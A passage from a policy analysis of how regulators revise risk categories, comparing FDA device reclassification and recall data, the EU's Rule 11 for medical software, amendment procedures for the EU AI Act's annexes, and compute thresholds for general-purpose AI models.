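| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated external defibrillators | March 2013 | February 2015 | 22 | Approval required |
| Metal-on-metal hips | January 2013 | February 2016 | 37 | Approval required |
| Transvaginal mesh for prolapse | May 2014 | January 2016 | 20 | Class II to III |
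| Electroconvulsive therapy devices | December 2015 | December 2018 | 36 | Class II for some uses |
| Mammography and similar software | June 2018 | January 2020 | 20 | Class III to II |

Revision probably sped up after the law changed. Most of the class III device types left over from 1976 were still unresolved at that point, and the FDA resolved nearly all of them over the next seven years. One of the last, a device that passes a weak current through the head to treat anxiety and insomnia, got its final order in December 2019.

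It is harder to say how much of this was due to the new procedure. GAO's report had embarrassed the agency in 2009, and the FDA had already begun a programme to clear the backlog before Congress acted. The hip recall added pressure. The five cases in the table are prominent ones rather than a representative sample, and even under the lighter procedure they took 20 to 37 months. The order also saves no time before the proposal. For hips, 29 months passed between DePuy's recall and the FDA's proposal, while the agency collected evidence and convened its panel.

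Making it easier to change a device's class helps companies as well as patients. The FDA used the same procedure to raise the class of mesh and lower the class of mammography software, so whether the procedure makes the system stricter depends on which cases the agency chooses to take up.

### What recalls can prove

Recalls give some evidence of whether the lighter 510(k) process lets dangerous devices through. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Only 21 of the devices (19%) had gone through premarket approval. The 510(k) process had cleared 71%, which works out at 80 devices, according to *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*, a summary by the National Research Center for Women & Families, where two of the three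 researchers worked. Another eight were exempt from review before sale.

These shares are striking because the 510(k) process is meant for low and moderate risks, but they are hard to interpret without the number of devices that took each route. The journal soon printed this objection in a letter by Connor, Lewis and colleagues (2011), *FDA recalls not as alarming as they seem*. In *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, an analysis for the Institute of Medicine, Maisel counted 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009, or nearly 3,500 a year, so eighty serious recalls in five years is a small number by comparison.

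GAO reports that manufacturers listed 50,189 devices with the FDA between October 2002 and September 2007, and gives the share that took each route.

| Route | Devices listed | Serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Recalls per 1,000 devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt from review | about 33,600 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 510(k) | about 15,600 | 80 | 5 |
| Premarket approval | about 500 | 21 | 42 |

Adjusting for the number of devices in each group reverses the ranking, with premarket approval devices having about eight times the serious recall rate of 510(k) devices. The exact ratio is unreliable because the data cover different periods and GAO rounds the share of devices with premarket approval to 1%. With that rounding, their true recall rate could be anywhere from 28 to 84 per 1,000.

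Pacemakers go through premarket approval because a faulty one can kill, so more of their defects lead to serious recalls. This doesn't show that the lighter 510(k) process is safer. A fairer test would compare class III devices that went through each process, and would separate faults a reviewer could have caught from those that arose later, such as in a bad factory batch.

Recall counts also leave out some of the harm. DePuy recalled the ASR hip in 2010, just after the study period ended. Johnson & Johnson withdrew its prolapse mesh in 2012 but described this as a commercial decision, not a recall. The count of 113 would therefore exclude both devices, which are the two best-known failures of the 510(k) process.

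In July 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process could not reliably show that a device was safe and effective, because it only compares a new device with an existing one, and nobody had systematically assessed the oldest predicates. The committee recommended replacing the process altogether, but said it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. Its criticism of the process is more convincing than the recall figures, because it follows from how the comparison works and would hold even if recalls were rare.

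The FDA declined to abolish the 510(k) process, and Congress kept it in the 2012 law. The consumer group Public Citizen reports in *Substantially Unsafe* that the device industry spent $33.3 million on lobbying in 2011 and had at least 225 lobbyists in the second half of that year. Public Citizen opposed the bills the industry wanted, and the spending does not prove that lobbying saved the process. Any replacement would have had to handle thousands of applications a year. At $870,000 each, full reviews of 3,500 devices would have cost the FDA about $3 billion a year.

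### Europe's Rule 11

The EU uses four classes for medical devices: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of an ordinary class I device declares for itself that the device meets the rules. For class IIa and above, the maker must involve a "notified body", an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products before sale.

Under the older EU rules, most stand-alone medical software was in class I because devices were sorted largely by how they touched the body or delivered energy to it, and software does neither. But a program that wrongly classifies a tumour as harmless can hurt a patient as badly as a faulty implant. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 therefore added Rule 11, which sorts software by the harm that could follow if its information is wrong. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a bad decision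 could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

The reasoning behind Rule 11 was sound, but the rule put so much software in higher classes that class I, the lowest, no longer separates harmless products from the rest. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a law firm's overview, says that virtually no medical device software is now in class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that the rule has also caught most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions.

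The new duties also required more outside assessors, known as notified bodies, than existed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes their number as "very low" when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By December 2025 there were 51 for medical devices other than laboratory tests. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, or about 750 for each notified body, though many sell only products that need no outside assessment.

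In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for devices already on the market because officials feared that hospitals would lose useful devices that nobody could certify in time. The new deadlines are the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the class. Software that Rule 11 moved out of class I can qualify for the later date. A program that legislators judged too risky for self-certification in 2017 may therefore stay on sale under the old rules until 31 December 2028, more than 11 years later.

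That extension applies only if, among other conditions, the maker does not significantly change the product's design or purpose. This condition makes sense for a scalpel, but it discourages improvements to software, because a company that substantially updates an old program must first get it certified under the new rules.

The Commission now accepts that extending the deadlines did not fix the underlying problem. On 16 December 2025 it proposed to amend the regulation, arguing that several requirements were out of proportion to the risks. According to Gleiss Lutz, the proposed Rule 11 would generally put software for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring in class I and list the situations that call for a higher class. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that experts at a conference said the changes would make classification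 clearer.

Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) lists the amendment to Rule 11 among the changes that may matter to manufacturers. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes to the classification rules modest, and says the new Rule 11 largely confirms that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above. Gleiss Lutz explains how both readings are possible. The exceptions are worded so broadly that software could fall into class IIa merely because people use it in "non-serious situations", and the new default would then rarely apply.

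The proposal is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. That day the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave safety gaps. Some of its members earn money from such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the manufacturers on the other side.

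Rule 11 came up for revision about four and a half years after it took effect, before it fully applied to older software. The main reason was evidence about cost, delay and the supply of devices. This is good evidence that the system was overloaded. But a rule can classify danger correctly and still fail because too few people are available to apply it, so evidence of overload doesn't show which programs are harmless enough for class I.

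### When a device's class decides its AI category

The dispute over Rule 11 also affects the AI Act. Under the Act, a medical device's AI is high-risk if the device needs third-party assessment, which depends mostly on the device's class.

If the maker of an app that uses AI to suggest daily exercises for mild back pain presents it as a treatment, current Rule 11 probably puts it in class IIa. A notified body must then be involved, which makes the AI high-risk. If the revised rule put the app in class I, the maker could certify it alone, and the AI would leave the high-risk tier. This would happen without any change to the program or any decision about the dangers of AI. Legislators might have changed the app's class because there were too few assessors for medical devices.

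Device law also affects AI law. Rule 11 moved most medical software into class IIa or above in 2017, before the AI Act existed, so the rule's drafters could not have known that they were also deciding which AI would be high-risk. When legislators adopted the Act in 2024, they took over those decisions. This spared them from classifying every kind of medical AI again, and it used the judgement of people who knew the products. But any mistake in how device law classifies a product automatically carries over into the AI Act.

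In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, which would have freed them from most of the high-risk duties whatever their class. Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026. They agreed instead that the Commission could limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A device's class therefore still affects its maker's duties, and makers of medical AI have to follow two negotiations to find out what those duties will be.

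### How far AI models resemble devices

CV-ranking software is fairly similar to a medical device. It has a stated purpose and a known type of customer, and someone could in principle record how it performs. A general-purpose model is much less similar, because it has no single intended use for an FDA reviewer to compare with that of a predicate device.

The reviewer next asks whether a difference in technology raises new types of safety questions. This question does suit AI models, which developers release in series. It is often reasonable to assume that a minor update is about as safe as the previous version. But a new model may be able to do something its predecessor could not, such as finding security flaws in well-protected software, and tests designed for the older model may not cover it. If governments ever let developers rely on earlier safety assessments, they would need to limit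 how many versions can pass before someone tests the model afresh, because the differences would otherwise add up, as they can with devices.

Slow revision is a bigger problem for AI than for medical devices. The FDA took seven or eight years to correct its regulation of hip implants and surgical mesh, and surgeons were still performing much the same operations at the end. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a category for models has to describe something that lasts longer than one product.

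A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user in a day, while a defective hip implant stays in the patient until a surgeon removes it. A late correction can therefore stop further harm from such a model more completely than from an implant. It does nothing for people the model has already harmed, and it cannot change copies that people have downloaded of openly available models.

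The evidence is also harder to get for AI. Australia's registry could detect the problem with the ASR because repeat operations are easy to count and hospitals reported every one, along with the make of the joint. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people whom software has wrongly rejected for a job. A wrongful rejection would be hard to define, because an employer never finds out how well the rejected applicant would have done.

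Device regulators have begun to adapt their procedures to software that keeps changing. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The European Commission (2025) has proposed letting manufacturers and notified bodies agree on similar plans. Such plans work for a program that reads retinal photographs, because its maker can say in advance what an improvement would look like and how to measure it, but the developer of a general-purpose model often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

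## How the annexes of the EU AI Act are amended

Two annexes to the EU AI Act determine most of what counts as high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and Annex III lists uses of AI, such as recruitment. The Commission can change Annex III by delegated act and must review it every year, but most other changes need a new law. So far only one new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed the Act's categories, and it did not change Annex III.

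### Two ways into the high-risk tier

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would normally qualify.

Section A of Annex I originally listed 12 laws. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under those laws, in addition to the product law's own requirements. Section B originally listed eight laws, mostly on vehicles, ships and aircraft. AI in those products can also be high-risk, but the EU is supposed to write matching duties into each product law over time, so a carmaker's duties will be in car law.

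Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it matches none of the listed uses.

A system that does match can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. Companies decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration form, and companies no longer have to summarise on it why they think the exemption applies. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell whether companies are using the exemption properly.

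Tenant-screening software is a good test of how the list can change. It ranks applicants for a flat by income, references and rental history. This is very similar to ranking job applicants, but Annex III has an entry for recruitment and none for housing. A tool that calculates a credit score probably falls under the entry on creditworthiness, in the area of essential services, but it is unclear whether a tool that relies on references and past addresses does. Respondents to a 2025 consultation said that the list did not clearly cover tenant screening, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

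### What the Commission can change alone

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). The Commission must weigh 11 criteria, including how widely the system is used, whether it has already caused harm or serious concern, whether those affected can opt out, how much power the user has over them, and what protection other EU laws give. It must also consider how easily the outcome can be reversed, and it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

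To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition is hard to meet because, if the high-risk duties protect anyone, dropping them lowers protection unless another law provides the same protection.

A use of moderate risk can fail both the test for joining the list and the test for leaving it. Suppose officials could score risk out of 100, the listed uses scored 60 or more, and any score above 30 counted as significant. A use scoring 45 could not be added, because it is less risky than the listed uses. But if legislators had included it in 2024, the Commission could not remove it, because its risk is still significant. In either case, only a new law could change the legislators' initial decision.

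Including too many uses in the first list can also lead to more being added. Article 7 doesn't specify which listed use a proposed addition must be compared with. If the use scoring 45 were on the list, the Commission could argue that other uses scoring 45 now met the test for being added.

Under the amended Article 97, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, Parliament or the Council can block a Commission delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. If both tell the Commission sooner that they will not object, the act can take effect before the period ends. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

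It is less clear when the Commission can start. Article 7 is in a part of the Act that applies only from 2 December 2027, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for it. But the power arguably already exists, since its five years began in 2024, and the European Commission says the Act's system of monitoring and revision operates even before the high-risk rules apply. If the Commission cannot use Article 7 until December 2027, then legislators who postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months also postponed the quickest way to correct the list of systems those duties cover.

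For tenant screening, the Commission would first have to decide whether renting out a home is an "essential private service". If it is, the case that tenant screening is risky enough to list looks fairly strong. Applicants need somewhere to live, have much less power than landlords, and cannot easily opt out if most landlords in a city use the same software. The Commission could compare the harm with that of credit scoring, which is already listed. On the stricter reading, a delegated act adopted on 2 December 2027 could take effect in March 2028, or earlier if Parliament and the Council both cleared it before then. Companies would presumably need time to prepare after that.

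If renting out a home falls outside all eight areas, the Commission cannot use Article 7 to add it to Annex III, however strong the evidence of harm. The same problem may arise with AI companions, which are chatbots that offer friendship or emotional support. Several respondents raised them in the consultation, but no heading in Annex III obviously covers them.

### The first annual review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list in Annex III and the list of banned practices in Article 5 need changing (European Commission, *Article 112*). The Commission reports its findings to Parliament and the Council. The review does not itself change the lists, but the Commission can then adopt a delegated act or propose a law.

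The first report appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. It recommended no change to Annex III. The European Commission had drawn on the views of member states, a public consultation with 547 responses, and 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

Many member states saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought it premature to change the list before the duties attached to it applied. In the consultation, around 20% of respondents suggested new uses, wider entries or new areas. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, so the other 80% includes an unknown number of respondents with no opinion.

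The incidents ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when the report came out. Officials set aside those that fell outside the Act, involved no actual harm or came under other parts of the law. About 30% remained, and a third of these, roughly 380 incidents, concerned areas in Annex III. Many involved uses already on the list, including software that scans CVs.

Some of the Commission's decisions show how the test of equal risk works. Cameras that detect traffic offences fall under law enforcement, but the Commission judged them less dangerous than the listed uses because the penalties are usually administrative. It also declined to add self-study software because there was little evidence of harm and no recorded incident.

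However, the absence of incidents is weak evidence. The OECD's database consists mostly of incidents reported in the media. A family that software has ranked last for a flat will rarely know it, and journalists are unlikely to take an interest. The European Commission acknowledges that such databases are incomplete and unverified.

The Commission put tenant screening on a list for further monitoring, along with car and home insurance, debt collection and AI companions. It plans to gather data on actual harm and look for gaps in the law. But the Act's duties to keep logs and report serious incidents apply to high-risk systems. Because tenant screening is not clearly listed as high-risk, officials will have less data on it than on recruitment. They can commission research or ask national authorities, but they will have to seek out evidence that would otherwise come from companies.

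The Commission reviews the eight area headings less often. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to extend them or add new ones.

### When only a new law will do

Adding new areas to Annex III, changing the list of product laws in Annex I and banning new practices all require ordinary legislation. The original Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, while the Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication.

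| Route | What it could do for tenant screening | Possible timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated act | Add it to Annex III, if housing fits an existing area | Around March 2028, or sooner with early clearance, on the stricter reading of Article 7 |
| Annual review | Gather evidence and recommend a change | Every year, with no legal effect of its own |
| New law | Add it directly, or create an area for housing | April 2029 at the Omnibus's pace or October 2031 at the original Act's, if the Commission made a proposal in August 2028 |

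Nobody has yet added a use to Annex III or removed one through any of these routes. When the Omnibus came into force in July 2026, the annex still listed the uses that legislators wrote into it in 2024.

### The redesign for general-purpose models

Legislators made a much larger change before they adopted the Act. The Commission published a blueprint for AI regulation in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The draft sorted AI by intended use, which left no place for general-purpose models, and this became obvious when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

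Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models in June 2023, and the final Act gave general-purpose models their own chapter. Although the chapter was added late, its duties have applied since August 2025, while those for the categories in the Commission's original draft will not apply until December 2027.

Some legal scholars argue that legislators could make this redesign only because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. After adoption, they say, its structure would have been too rigid to change.

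The argument is right about the Act's own amendment procedures. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to an existing area, but it can't create a category for models without a specific use. The Commission could have identified this problem in an annual review, but the review alone couldn't have fixed it.

It is less convincing about legislation. If legislators had adopted the draft in mid-2022 and the Commission had needed six months after ChatGPT's release to propose an amendment, the amendment could have become law in early 2024 at the Omnibus's pace, a few months before the real Act. At the original Act's pace, it would have taken until July 2026. Early adoption might therefore have caused a two-year delay or none, and we can't tell which from one episode.

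There were also warnings before ChatGPT. OpenAI was already lobbying in June 2022 over whether general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a comparison of the negotiating texts, dates the Council's position to December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. That position already contained rules for general-purpose systems. An Act adopted in 2022 might therefore have covered them, though probably less well than the final Act did.

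Being a draft did help in another way. While a proposal is under negotiation, Parliament and the Council can add things that the Commission never suggested. Once the law is adopted, they normally have to wait for the Commission to propose an amendment. The Omnibus gave them that chance in 2025, and they used it to ban a practice that the Commission's proposal had left out. Whether a proposal to change a law is under negotiation therefore seems to matter more than whether the law has been adopted.

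### How the Omnibus passed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, after consultations revealed problems that could jeopardise the start of key parts of the Act. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a disagreement over Annex I delayed them. They reached a deal on 7 May, according to *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) by the law firm Heuking.

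Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III would have begun.

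That deadline probably explains much of the speed. Without an agreement by August, companies would have had legal duties with no settled way to meet them. An amendment to add tenant screening would have no such deadline, so eight months is probably an optimistic estimate of how fast the EU can revise the Act.

### Changes to dates

| Duty | Original start | New start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
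| High-risk duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

None of these changes moves a system from one category to another.

For some systems, however, the delay could become permanent. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Before the Omnibus, the cut-off for uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It is now 2 December 2027. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool in early 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Legislators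 also made clear that selling one unit before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long. But it gives companies a reason not to improve their products, much as Europe's transition rules for medical software do. For example, a company that wants to make its rankings fairer might have to put the whole system through a conformity assessment for the first time.

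### Changes to categories

The Omnibus changed the high-risk category mainly by narrowing the term "safety component". Legislators kept the old wording and added an explanation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under this explanation, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which excludes AI meant solely for convenience or efficiency.

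As an exception, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its maker intended. Software that sends lifts to busy floors to reduce waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but it would be one if a fault could make a lift move with its doors open. Heuking concludes that the new definition narrows the high-risk tier, which seems right, but a company still has to work out what would happen if its software failed.

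In a smaller change, AI in a product no longer counts as high-risk just because the product needs outside assessment for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Legislators moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI that acts as a safety component in an industrial robot can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only this one.

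The change for machinery therefore mostly affects which law a company has to read, provided the Commission finishes on time. If it doesn't, high-risk AI in machines could go without the new duties while similar AI in lifts has to meet them. This could well happen, since the Commission missed its deadline for the classification guidelines by more than three months.

The Commission's new power to lift duties where product law gives equivalent protection covers every product that stays in Section A, not only medical devices. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. When a duty is lifted, the product stays in its category but has fewer requirements to meet, so a count of high-risk systems would not show the change.

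### The new bans

The largest change to the categories made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

Companies are banned from selling a system made for this purpose. They are also banned from selling a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. People and organisations that use AI break the ban only if they set out to create the material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or edits that expose no more of the person than the original did.

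The Act's other categories for AI systems depend largely on a system's purpose. Here, an image generator with no filters can be banned while another with the same purpose and abilities is allowed because its filters are good. A company can leave the banned category by fixing its product, but a company selling recruitment software cannot leave its category that way. This may be a better way to draw categories for general-purpose systems, although someone has to decide what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard, and the answer will change as people find ways around the filters.

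Cuatrecasas traces the ban to the positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to extend the list of banned practices, so the member states changed their minds within ten months. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. Nor did the ban come out of the annual review; the Commission identified the gap in its first annual report, but published the report 13 days after negotiators had agreed to close it.

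### Self-correction, or categories fixed too soon

One reading of the Omnibus is that legislators corrected the AI Act early. They found a definition that was too broad, a harmful practice that the Act had left out and a deadline that companies could not reasonably meet, and they dealt with all three before the high-risk duties applied to anyone. American device regulators had a worse record with surgical mesh.

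But the Act's own amendment procedures played little part in these corrections. The Commission used no delegated act, and the annual review reported too late to influence the ban. The corrections came from ordinary legislation, which the EU could have used even without a review clause. They also came before the high-risk duties applied, when few companies had built a business around them, so they are weak evidence of how easily the EU will correct a category once it is in use.

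Another reading is that the EU fixed its categories before it had the technical standards needed to apply them. Legislators' explanation for the delay supports this reading, since they blamed late standards and guidance, and member states that had not set up their national authorities in time. They did not suggest that recruitment, education or any other use had been wrongly classed as high-risk.

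On dates, the evidence fits this second reading better. The EU's mistake was to promise a starting date that depended on work that others had yet to do. This doesn't mean the EU should have waited to set the categories. Standards bodies need to know which systems they are writing for, and it is hard to write an accuracy standard for recruitment software before anyone has decided that such software needs one.

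To fix this, the Commission proposed that the duties for Annex III begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The Council and Parliament rejected this condition and fixed the start at 2 December 2027. This gave companies more certainty, but it also gives them the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Under either version, if the standards were still missing in December 2027, legislators would again have to choose between enforcing unclear duties and postponing them.

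It is too early to tell whether Annex III lists the right uses, because nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. The European Commission expects to judge the list better once it has practical experience, but the Omnibus has delayed the duties that would provide it. When the Commission reports on the area headings in August 2028, it will have at most eight months of evidence from the duties in force. The next such report is due in 2032. If Annex III lacks a heading that would cover tenant screening, and eight months of evidence isn't enough to reveal the gap, applicants rejected by the software may have to wait four more years for another review.

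## Computing power as a stand-in for risk

Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act late in the process. It sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Act's annexes define their categories in words. President Biden in 2023, and later legislators in California and New York, also set compute thresholds. Anyone can see when a numerical threshold has fallen behind the technology, so compute thresholds are a useful test of how quickly lawmakers correct a category they know is wrong.

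### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about a model's risk, which training compute measures only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and compute as a "very imperfect" one, because compute is only a rough indicator of capabilities. The paper still supports using compute thresholds to decide which models need a closer look, since compute is fairly easy to measure.

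A developer also knows early how much computing power a model will use, whereas nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out that developers have to reserve large numbers of chips in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give further reasons for using compute. Officials did not think they could write a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose, whereas compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure. Models with more training compute also generally scored higher on tests, so compute was a decent guide to capability. Because a training run at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions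 of euros, the threshold did not affect small companies.

### The arithmetic

For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

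Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 18 trillion tokens. That comes to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 21% below the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B would have passed the threshold if Alibaba had trained it on 23 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives the same totals for both models.

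Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count toward the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

The figure is harder to calculate than the formula suggests. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate it from the model's design or from the use of their chips, according to WSGR Data Advisor. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, says that no standard method exists and that developers cannot separate out the computation used to generate any machine-written text in their training data.

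A developer can measure its own compute well enough for most purposes, but outsiders such as rivals and campaign groups often cannot check the figure. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" estimate may be wrong by a factor of three and a "speculative" one by a factor of 30.

### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Who can change the number | Changed so far? |
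| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, model testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission, by delegated act | No |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | The Commission | Yes, from 10^22 in the draft |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | The Commerce Department | No; revoked in January 2025 |
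| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting | The legislature | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, from January 2027 | The legislature | No |

The American order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This early exception reflected how much risk can differ between models trained with the same amount of compute.

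SB 53 includes fine-tuning and other later training in its computing power total, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only legislators can change them.

The only compute threshold that has changed is in the least formal text, the Commission's guidelines. The draft opened for consultation on 22 April 2025 used 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The final version, published 87 days later, raised the figure to 10^23. Officials had realised that the models below 10^23 in their examples came from universities and non-profit groups, which they did not think the Act should cover.

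Under the guidelines, the Act's wording also takes precedence over the compute threshold, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

### More models than expected

Negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. By then, developers had announced only about four of the models Epoch AI now lists above that threshold, starting with GPT-4 in March. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still referred to "a few models". The Commission said in early 2025 that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

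Epoch AI now lists 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that may be. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number must be higher. Developers announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace the list would have reached about 69 by December 2026, and the pace has probably risen. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

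The growing count matters because not all these models are at the frontier. In March 2023, the threshold was nearly half the compute of the largest known training run, GPT-4's, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is only 2% of the largest known run since then, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The biggest runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a model at the threshold uses as much compute as the largest models used roughly two and a half years earlier.

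Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* warned that thresholds might have to rise as more models exceeded them. Epoch also expected the first training run above 10^26 FLOP in 2024 or 2025. In its data, the first was Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the American executive order the month before, so in Epoch's data, no model released while the order was in force had reached its main threshold.

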